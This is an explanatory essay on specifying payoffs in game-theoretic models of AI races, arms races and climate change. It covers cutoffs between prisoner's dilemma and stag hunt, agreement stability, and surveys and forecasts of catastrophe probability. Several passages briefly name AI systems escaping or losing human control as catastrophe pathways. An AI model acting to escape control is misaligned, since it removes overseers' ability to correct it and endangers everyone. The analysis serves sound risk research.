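# Why payoffs are hard to specify in games about AI governance, security dilemmas and climate change

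## What a payoff specification contains

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what other parties choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first formulated the theory in general terms in 1944, and strategists soon applied it to nuclear weapons. Researchers now use it to study whether rivals will cooperate to avoid a catastrophe, such as whether AI developers will slow down for safety, hostile states will stop arming, or countries will cut their greenhouse gas emissions. The answer depends on payoffs, the numbers that express how much each party values each outcome.

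An analyst of a real rivalry has to estimate the payoffs, whereas a textbook author can choose them. If a catastrophe has never happened, there is no record from which to estimate how likely it is or how bad it would be. Two analysts who agree on who the rivals are and what they can do can therefore assign different payoffs and disagree about whether cooperation is possible.

### Players, choices and equilibrium

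A game differs from an ordinary decision because another player responds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of kicking a rock down a hill, which requires knowing the rock's mass, the slope and little else. Someone who wants to kick a person down the hill also has to consider how the victim will react.

The simplest games have two players with two choices each. Suppose two firms must each adopt one of two charging plugs without knowing what the other will pick, and customers buy only if the plugs match. Plug A is a much better design than plug B.

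| | Firm 2: plug A | Firm 2: plug B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: plug A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1: plug B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell gives a pair of payoffs, the row player's first. The eight numbers together form the payoff specification, which assigns a payoff to every player for every combination of choices. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Both firms choosing plug A is an equilibrium. So is both choosing plug B, since a firm that switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. Each firm prefers the first, but the second also meets the definition.

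In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome that both players would like to reach is no equilibrium at all. Police hold two robbers and can convict each of a lesser theft, worth two years in prison. They offer each the same deal: a prisoner who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves ten years. If both confess, both serve five. With 4 for going free, 3 for two years, 2 for five years and 0 for ten, the matrix is:

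| | Prisoner 2: stay silent | Prisoner 2: confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner 1: stay silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Prisoner 1: confess** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Confessing gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other stays silent, and 2 instead of 0 if the other confesses. So both confess and serve five years, when they would have served two if both had stayed silent. A promise made beforehand does not help, because neither can enforce it. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

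The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave it these numbers:

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. Some authors call this game an assurance game or a trust dilemma, because doubt about the other hunter can keep each from cooperating. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so he hunts hare. With these payoffs, he needs to be more than 75 per cent confident that the other will hunt stag before the stag becomes the better choice.

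As Skyrms points out, Rousseau didn't specify what a hare is worth, what a share of the deer is worth, or how likely the hunt is to succeed even if everyone stays put. Had Skyrms valued the hare at 1, every hunter would rank the outcomes just as before, but would need only 25 per cent confidence in the others to hunt the deer.

### Ordinal and cardinal payoffs

Ordinal payoffs only rank outcomes from best to worst. If a player prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, the payoffs 3, 2 and 1 express this as well as 7,326, 12.6 and minus a million. A ranking is enough for the prisoner's dilemma, since each prisoner only has to see which of two payoffs is larger. With cardinal payoffs, the sizes of the differences also matter, so a player can weigh a risk against a gain.

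When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares a gamble with an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 to one with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble looks better because its average is 3, while the second's is 2.5. But if the numbers are only ranks, replacing the 5 with a 10 preserves their order and raises the second average to 5, which makes the second gamble look better even though nobody's preferences have changed.

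Within games, too, the same ranking of outcomes can produce different strategic situations. *α-Rank-Collections* (Pieroth and Bichler, 2022) analyzes a contest in which two rivals want one indivisible prize and each can fight or yield. If both fight, each is equally likely to win the prize or suffer defeat. Both prefer the prize to nothing and nothing to defeat. If the prize is worth 4, nothing 0 and defeat −2, a fight is worth 1 on average, so fighting back is better than yielding and the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. If the prize is worth 2 and defeat −4, a fight is worth −1 on average, so a player whose rival fights does better to yield. The ranking is the same in both versions, but the game changes when the average value of a fight falls below 0, the value of getting nothing.

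Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive cardinal payoffs from choices between lotteries. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. An analyst can measure where Bangkok falls between the other two by offering a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery that gives either Cardiff or Amsterdam, then adjusting the odds until the person is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, and the analyst sets Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is worth 0.75. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's value multiplied by its probability.

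The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 would describe the same person. Nobody can therefore tell from the numbers whether one player cares more about an outcome than another does, and adding two countries' payoffs together requires a further assumption about how their scales compare.

The method also assumes that the player has settled preferences over the lotteries. People plausibly have such preferences about holidays, but philosophers doubt that a rational agent must be able to compare, say, two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. To put a government's payoffs on a cardinal scale, an analyst would need to know what chance of national destruction the government would accept in return for a lasting military lead, and the government may have no settled preference about that.

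### The three cases

In AI governance the players are companies or, more often in the formal models, states, and they choose how fast to build. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The catastrophe might be a system that escapes control, new weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, or a war between great powers, and it would harm both countries, whichever had accelerated. Katzke and Futerman (2024) considered similar dangers in the race to superintelligence and concluded that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Root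 (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, added sabotage and pre-emptive strikes to the choices of the United States and China. His starting model is a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, though he found that cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

In the security case, the players are states that choose whether to arm or, in a crisis, whether to strike first. The catastrophe is a war that neither wanted, and for the loser perhaps the end of its sovereignty. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes how many of the measures a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and those states respond with similar measures. The navy that guarded Britain's shipping lanes, for example, could also seize Germany's trade and colonies. Analysts also disagree about the matrix here.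 *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which building weapons costs 1 and a state that gets them first takes 2 from its rival, so T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2. For states content with the status quo, Jervis used the stag hunt, in which each state prefers mutual disarmament to being the only one armed.

Climate change has many more players than the other two cases, close to two hundred countries. Each chooses how far to cut its emissions, while the choices in the other two cases are often yes or no. The country that cuts bears the cost early, but the benefit goes to everyone, much of it to people not yet born. *Game Theory*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety, Ethics, and Society, gives climate change as an example of a collective action problem, in which it is hard to make those who cause a harm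 pay its full cost to others. In many of the models, catastrophe comes after a tipping point is crossed. This is a physical level, such as a stock of greenhouse gases, beyond which damage is severe and perhaps irreversible.

A description of this kind is rarely enough to determine which game the players are in. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks with six standard two-by-two games. The model classified 604 of them as involving real strategic interaction and matched each of those to three games on average. Its instructions were to list every plausible match, so the average probably exaggerates the ambiguity. The model then invented payoffs between −10 and 10 to fit the game already chosen. That is reasonable for testing how AI systems behave, but an analyst who wants to know which game two real states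 are playing has to work from the payoffs to the game.

### The payoff formula

In all three cases a choice leads to several possible outcomes, and each outcome plays out over years. A player's payoff from a set of choices is the sum, over possible outcomes, of the probability of the outcome times the discounted sum of its value over time:

**Uᵢ(s) = Σₒ P(o | s) × [ Σₜ Dᵢ(t) × Vᵢ(o, t) ]**

Here *s* is the combination of all the players' choices, *o* is a possible outcome, and P(o | s) is the probability of that outcome given those choices. Vᵢ(o, t) is the value to player *i* of living with the outcome in year *t*, and Dᵢ(t) is the weight the player gives to that year. Uᵢ(s) is the number that goes in the matrix cell for *s*.

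Published models usually compress all this into a few symbols. In the RAND model, a country that accelerates alone has the payoff (1 − x)A + xB − c, where *x* is the chance that the slower country still arrives first, A is the benefit of being first, B is the benefit of being second, and *c* is the shared cost of the added risk. Abraham and colleagues define A as an expected present value, already discounted and adjusted for uncertainty, so A covers the whole bracket in the formula and some of the probabilities too. Similarly, *c* combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. This makes it easy to see how the conclusion depends on A, B and *c*, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide how large *c* is.

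The probabilities are hard to fill in because people usually estimate a probability by counting past events. A traveller who watches a bridge for long enough can record the rockfalls and put the chance of being hit at 10 per cent. There is no series of past AGI projects, or of nuclear wars between great powers, to count. The formula also requires a separate probability of disaster for each combination of choices, so an analyst must estimate how much the danger rises when one country speeds up, and how much further it rises when both do.

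An analyst has to list the possible combinations of choices before assigning payoffs to them. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compares three situations: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build, in which case they have "spent a good deal of money" to no effect. The memorandum recommends building, but it omits the fourth combination, in which neither builds. Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

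The value term, V, is hard to estimate for extreme outcomes. Economists can estimate the cost of a flooded harbour from past floods, but they have never measured anything close to a collapse of agriculture or the loss of political independence. A large enough loss can outweigh everything else in the sum even when multiplied by a small probability, so the least certain number may matter most. The subscript *i* identifies the player, but when the player is a state, its payoff might reflect the interests of its leader, its present citizens, its future citizens or people abroad, and its rivals have to guess which. Jervis stressed that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from their actual situation, and that some will give up more than others for added security.

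D depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the weight given to future benefits and losses falls. At 3 per cent a year, a loss a century away counts for about 5 per cent of the same loss today, and at 1 per cent, about 37 per cent. Economists disagree about the right rate, partly for ethical reasons that data cannot resolve. The analyst must also decide where the sum over *t* should stop. If an outcome includes human extinction, the analyst needs a rule for valuing everything that would otherwise have followed, and the choice of rule can outweigh the rest of the calculation.

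Payoffs are easier to specify in a sealed-bid auction for a tonne of copper. Suppose a trader bids $9,000 for metal that sells on the exchange for $9,500. Winning is worth $500 and losing is worth nothing. If such a bid has won six in ten past auctions, the expected payoff is $300. The trader resells within days, so discounting hardly matters and the sum over time ends with the resale. The payoff belongs to the trader's firm, which keeps the profit. Payoffs in real auctions are often harder to specify, since the buyer of a radio licence, for example, has to forecast years of revenue. But Pieroth and Bichler think money may be an adequate measure of payoffs in spectrum sales and electricity markets.

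Analysts can also use auctions to find mistakes in their models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory, if bidders repeatedly depart from the predicted equilibrium and are no longer learning, the analyst should conclude that the model is wrong. The payoffs are among the likeliest sources of the error. This correction takes many rounds of play, but in the RAND model AGI arrives only once and ends the game. A nuclear war or a crossed climate threshold would also leave little chance to revise the payoffs.

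## How the size of payoffs decides which game is played

In several recent models of an AI race, changing one number can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even though the players, their choices and the scenario stay the same.

### The cutoff in the RAND model

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the first country to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B, which is still positive because it can adopt the technology later. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to arrive first. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance *x* is below one half, and both bear the cost *c* if either accelerates. Leaving aside a repeated version of the game, in which returns earned along the way also count, a country's expected payoffs are:

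| | Rival: baseline | Rival: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerated** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. A country that accelerates raises its chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, but accelerating also subtracts *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the country does better by accelerating, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller, the country does better by matching its rival's restraint, and the game is a stag hunt.

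Even if only the rival accelerates, both countries bear *c*. Holding back would then only lower a country's chance of winning, so mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large *c* is.

Take A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 6, so the cutoff is 1.2. A value of *c* on either side of it gives these payoffs:

| | c = 0.5 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep to baseline** | 7 | 7 |
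| **Accelerating alone** | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| **Both accelerate** | 6.5 | 5 |
| **Keeping to baseline alone** | 5.3 | 3.8 |

At 0.5, a country does better by accelerating alone than by sharing in mutual restraint. At 2 it does worse.

Both *c* and the cutoff depend on uncertain estimates. A *c* of 1.2 could be a 1 per cent chance of losing 120 or a 10 per cent chance of losing 12. An analyst who accepts the 1 per cent chance but thinks the loss would be 240 gets a *c* of 2.4, which makes the game a stag hunt. The cutoff depends on the gain from racing, which is also uncertain. If cutting corners barely helps, so that x = 0.45, the cutoff falls to 0.3. If it helps a great deal, so that x = 0.1, the cutoff is 2.4.

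The size of *c* still matters once the game is a stag hunt. In this model, a country should hold back only if its confidence that the rival will do the same exceeds the cutoff divided by *c*. With a cutoff of 1.2, it needs to be more than 60 per cent confident when *c* is 2, but only more than 10 per cent confident when *c* is 12.

### A cutoff for the probability of catastrophe

The 2026 LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* separates the probability of catastrophe from its size. Two sides choose whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every task. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, they are equally likely to win the race. A winner that keeps control of its AI gains W, and the loser loses W. With probability *p*, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides lose D.

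A side that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD. This is better than the 0 from mutual restraint only if *p* is below

**W / (W + D)**

Below this cutoff the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If the loss is nine times the gain, the cutoff is 10 per cent. If it is 99 times the gain, the cutoff is 1 per cent. With W = 1 and D = 9, the payoffs on either side of the cutoff are:

| | p = 5% | p = 20% |
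|---|---|---|
| **Neither builds** | 0 | 0 |
| **Building alone** | 0.5 | −1 |
| **Both build** | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| **Holding back alone** | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The post replies to people such as Hunter Ash, who had written that holding back makes no sense unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model the cutoff is 50 per cent when D equals W, so Ash's figure is right only if the gain from victory is larger than the loss from catastrophe. Whether any victory could be worth that much depends on how one values the long-run future.

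The cutoff does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, so, as the post points out, fear of a rival's victory can never turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That fear does make cooperation harder to reach. At *p* = 20 per cent in the example above, a side needs to be more than 44 per cent confident that its rival will hold back in order to cooperate. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the figure rises to 62 per cent.

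The same cutoff appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where two players instead choose when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy ends the game. The leader's expected payoff is the prize V times the chance that the system is aligned with human aims, minus the damage D times the chance that it is not, minus the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything and the investment is small, deployment has a positive expected payoff when the chance of misalignment is below V / (V + D). The prize and the chance of alignment can change over time in this model, so a player who should wait today might reasonably deploy later.

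### When it pays to pause alone

In both the RAND model and the LessWrong post, a side that expects its rival to race should race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a state should pause even if it expects its rival to race. In its model, two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. A pause is temporary, and if both states pause, one of them still wins in the end and does so safely.

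A state has three possible outcomes: a safe win, worth 1; a safe loss, worth 1 − W; and a catastrophe, which costs both states C. W now stands for the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes all. A state that pauses and wins never causes a catastrophe, but one that races and wins avoids it only with probability *s*. Roussel and colleagues set *s* at 0.85, taking the 15 per cent risk from surveys of experts.

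Racing also makes a state faster. How much this helps depends on σ, which measures how much luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always succeeds. A state that races against an equally capable rival that pauses wins 82 per cent of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68 per cent when σ is 0.2.

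Write *k* for (1 − s)/σ, the boost from racing, and *q* for the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

**C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e⁻ᵏ) × q − 1**

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

**C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (eᵏ − 1) × q − 1**

Suppose the states are equally capable, so that *q* is 0.5, and the winner takes all. With σ at 0.1, *k* is 1.5. Mutual pausing becomes stable when C reaches about 1.6, and pausing alone pays when C reaches about 8.9. Three values of C give three different games:

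| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Racing alone** | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| **Both race** | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| **Pausing alone** | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

At C = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both states race. Roussel and colleagues class this under Preemption. At C = 4 it is a stag hunt, which they call Trust. At C = 10 each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

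If σ is 0.2, the two cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Both states would then pause without trusting each other if a catastrophe were three times as bad as a safe win is good, whereas with σ at 0.1 they would still need trust. But σ is hard to observe and has no natural unit.

Their fourth case, Subversion, arises when one state has a clear lead. Suppose σ is back at 0.1 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. For any C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Two states that share the same estimate of C can therefore make opposite choices.

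The 15 per cent risk affects the result in two ways, because in the model a riskier race is also a faster one. If the risk were 5 per cent, the cutoff for mutual pausing would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, but the cutoff for pausing alone would fall from 8.9 to 5.2. So even if the risk is lower than Roussel and colleagues assume, it does not follow that states will race.

### Whether an agreement would hold

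A state that has already agreed to hold back faces a similar calculation. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines agreements that rely on a special processor attached to each AI chip. The processor would let a state prove to others how it has used the chip, or would block forbidden uses.

In their model, a state either keeps to the agreement or secretly breaks it. Once the other side detects a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and both race. Continued cooperation is worth 1, and winning the race is worth U. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the first to defect wins a race that doesn't, the agreement is stable when

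**U × (1 − p) × w < 1**

Aarne and Petrie suggest that U is at most 1.5 and *p* at least 10 per cent. At those limits, the agreement holds as long as *w* is below 74 per cent, so a state would need odds of about three to one to make cheating worthwhile. They think chips that reveal violations quickly would keep *w* closer to 50 per cent, because the rival could respond before the cheater had built much of a lead.

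Their case depends heavily on U. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between two views of what states want. U would be near 1 for a state that cares mainly about keeping what it has. For a state that values each additional share of the world's resources equally, it would be between 2 and 10, depending on how much the state expected to hold under the agreement. With the same 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the agreement fails once *w* passes 56 per cent if U is 2, or 11 per cent if U is 10. At U = 10, the risk would have to exceed 80 per cent to deter a state with an even chance of winning.

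They also state that if *p* is above 1/U, the agreement is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning. The correct condition, from their own inequality, is that *p* exceeds 1 − 1/U. This correction lowers the required risk from 67 to 33 per cent for U = 1.5, which strengthens their case, but raises it from 10 to 90 per cent for U = 10.

Giving defeat and catastrophe the same value also favours stability. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth 0.3, the cutoff drops from 74 to 68 per cent. Persuading the leading country to sign may be harder still. With an 80 per cent chance of winning and U at 1.5, it would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above one in six or the weaker side offered concessions that made cooperation worth more.

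### The case for a stag hunt and the case for a prisoner's dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the game is a stag hunt, using the assumptions of those who want to race. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and want above all to survive. If so, a rival that saw the project nearing completion would have reason to attack it, because a finished system could make the rival's nuclear deterrent useless. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions.

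On this argument, the prize and the danger grow together. In the RAND model, a larger prize (A) alone pushes the game towards a prisoner's dilemma, but not if the danger (*c*) rises with it. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent and list this among the assumptions that could change their results.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustration of the game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their reasoning requires a payoff of 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone, although their printed matrix reverses these two. With the payoffs their reasoning requires, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent confident that its rival will, which fits their claim that verification of a treaty could be far from perfect.

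A second example in the same paper leads to a much stricter requirement. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would do the same. Both examples fit the claim that states would rather cooperate if they could trust each other, but they imply very different standards for a treaty's inspectors.

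The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if each developer does better by racing alone than under mutual restraint, and better under mutual restraint than when both race. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) argues informally that both conditions plausibly hold. A developer that accelerates while others wait could capture a whole market or gain a decisive strategic lead, and one that waits while others accelerate risks elimination. Dasdan argues that even a likely winner would prefer mutual restraint, because an AI catastrophe would strike winners and losers alike and might make the expected value of winning negative.

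That last step counts against the conclusion. If winning has a negative expected value and mutual restraint is worth at least 0, a developer has no reason to race alone, and the game is a stag hunt. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger is large enough for both sides to regret the race but too small to deter either from racing alone. In the LessWrong post's model, with a loss nine times the gain, any probability of catastrophe between 0 and 10 per cent meets this condition. A prisoner's dilemma is therefore possible across a range of risks, but not when the risk is overwhelming. Dasdan acknowledges that the payoff conditions may not hold in general, and adds that rivals might still regret a race for ordinary reasons, such as duplicated research and bidding wars for staff.

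If the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing, a small enough risk can also remove the dilemma. Both sides then prefer a race to mutual restraint, and the LessWrong post calls this game Deadlock. The claim that a race is regrettable but unavoidable therefore needs evidence that the risk is large enough to make mutual restraint better for both sides, but small enough that each side would still race.

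Companies and countries are already racing, but this does not show which game they are playing, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in the stag hunt as well. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good for the racers "even selfishly", however fast they are going. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a critical number of firms, each firm races even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A two-player matrix cannot show this effect, because it depends on the number of firms.

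### Disagreements about structure and about size

Some of these disputes are about how the world works, and better estimates of the payoffs would not resolve them. The three race models differ on what happens when both sides hold back and on whether a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely:

| | If both hold back | Does a second racer add to the danger? | Does a worse defeat raise the cutoff for mutual restraint? |
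|---|---|---|---|
| **Abraham and colleagues** | A slower race | No | Yes |
| ***The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*** | No race | No | No |
| **Roussel and colleagues** | A safe race | Yes | Yes |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind", and he considered any arms control agreement extremely unstable for that reason. This fear can create a prisoner's dilemma if restraint means a slower or safer race, because a state that holds back may still lose, and the worse defeat would be, the more it gains by speeding up. If restraint instead means that nobody builds AGI, a state has no defeat to fear as long as the others also hold back.

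A large enough catastrophe could make trust unnecessary only if a second racer adds to the danger, because only then does a state reduce the risk by pausing while its rival races. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses against an equally capable racing rival has an 18 per cent chance of winning safely when σ is 0.1. Its pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent, and if C is large enough, this reduction outweighs the lost speed. In the RAND model, a lone pause does not reduce the danger. The LessWrong post makes the same assumption, but its author notes in the comments that if a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, mutual restraint might become the only equilibrium over a range of high risks.

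Ash's objection is also partly about the structure of the game. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, and it can retaliate if attacked. The post assigns 0 to each side if neither strikes, −2 to a side that strikes first and suffers retaliation, −4 to each if both strike, and −5 to a side that holds back while the other strikes. This is a stag hunt, since neither side wants to strike unless it expects the other to. Ash argues that building AGI and using it are the same act, so a state that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. The post replies that the risk of losing control can deter a state from building AGI, much as retaliation deters it from striking. If Ash accepts this, the remaining disagreement is about how large *p* is and how large D is relative to W.

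*The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, makes a similar distinction in its account of the Roussel model. It separates the claim that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest from the claim that the necessary conditions hold today. Two governments could accept the same model and agree that catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory is good. If one puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the other at 20, the first sees a prisoner's dilemma and the second a stag hunt. Better evidence could bring their estimates closer, but it would not settle whether a pause means a slower race or no race at all.

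## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe without precedent

Governments cannot resolve a disagreement about the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe by counting past cases. They can count the years without one, but those years constrain the probability less than one might expect.

### What a run of quiet years shows

At least two rival states have had nuclear weapons since the first Soviet test in 1949, and in the 77 years since then nobody has used one in war. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is a constant *p*, the chance of 77 quiet years is (1 − p)⁷⁷:

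| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 4% | 4% | 98% |

The years without such a war make a yearly chance of 4 per cent implausible, but they do little to distinguish between the other three estimates. Someone who began with even odds between 0.1 and 1 per cent would now favour the lower figure by only two to one. Yet a war in the coming century is unlikely if the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent and likely if it is 1 per cent.

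Laplace's law of succession gives a single estimate, 1/(n + 2), for the probability of an event that has not occurred in *n* trials. For nuclear war this is 1/79, or 1.3 per cent a year. The figure depends heavily on the rule's starting assumption that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions that a naive use of the same rule puts the chance of human extinction within a century at no more than about 1 per cent. But almost all the centuries used in that estimate had no nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI. *ARCHES* argues that if extinction comes this century, human activity will almost certainly have caused it.

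Conditions also changed within the 77 years. The number of nuclear states grew from two to nine, and the superpowers installed hotlines and better warning systems, so no single *p* describes the whole period. Analysts can count near misses such as false alarms, but they have to guess how close each one came to war. There are no years of exposure to count for superintelligence.

Extinction raises a further difficulty, since it would leave nobody to record it. If a thousand worlds each had a 4 per cent yearly chance of extinction, about 43 would still be inhabited after 77 years, and everyone on them would find no extinction in their past. People can only observe such a past, whether the danger was large or small. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the past as evidence of safety, because observers are more likely to exist if the danger is small. The difficulty is milder for a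 nuclear war that most people would survive.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A catastrophe without precedent has no past frequency to use as an estimate, so analysts ask people for their judgment. In AI, a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is called p(doom). There is no scientific way to determine this probability, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, puts it at 99 per cent. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to many machine learning experts knowing little about the central ideas of AI safety.

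The largest survey is the work of Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which a journal published in 2025. In October 2023 they wrote to about 18,500 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for taking part and described the survey only vaguely, so as not to attract people with strong views on its subject. The response rate was 15 per cent, or 2,778 people. Nearly all of them answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI, and random subsets answered one of three questions about extinction:

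| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, once machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

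The medians are similar, but individual answers vary widely. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the group that considered only loss of control gave a median twice as high. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, and the 5-point difference is small compared with the differences between individuals. It can still be enough to change a game. In the LessWrong post's model, if the loss is twelve times the gain, the cutoff is 7.7 per cent, which is between the two medians.

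Other parts of the survey show much larger effects of wording. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put the date for a 50% chance of every occupation being automated at 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost six orders of magnitude lower when the question included example odds for other rare events.

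Estimates also depend on who answers. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the 1,321 researchers in the table, and their median answer fell between 40 and 60 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between the audience and the researchers mainly to self-selection in the audience, but also mentions a small change in the question and two years of progress in AI.

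### Forecasting tournaments

AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, therefore brought experts on nuclear, biological and AI risks together with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. It counted as a catastrophe any event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median forecasts for the period up to 2100, as the organisers reported them in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*:

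| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe from any cause** | 20% | 9% |
| **Extinction from any cause** | 6% | 1% |
| **Nuclear catastrophe** | 8% | 4% |
| **Extinction through nuclear war** | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The two groups came closest on nuclear war and differed most on AI. Participants argued for several months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

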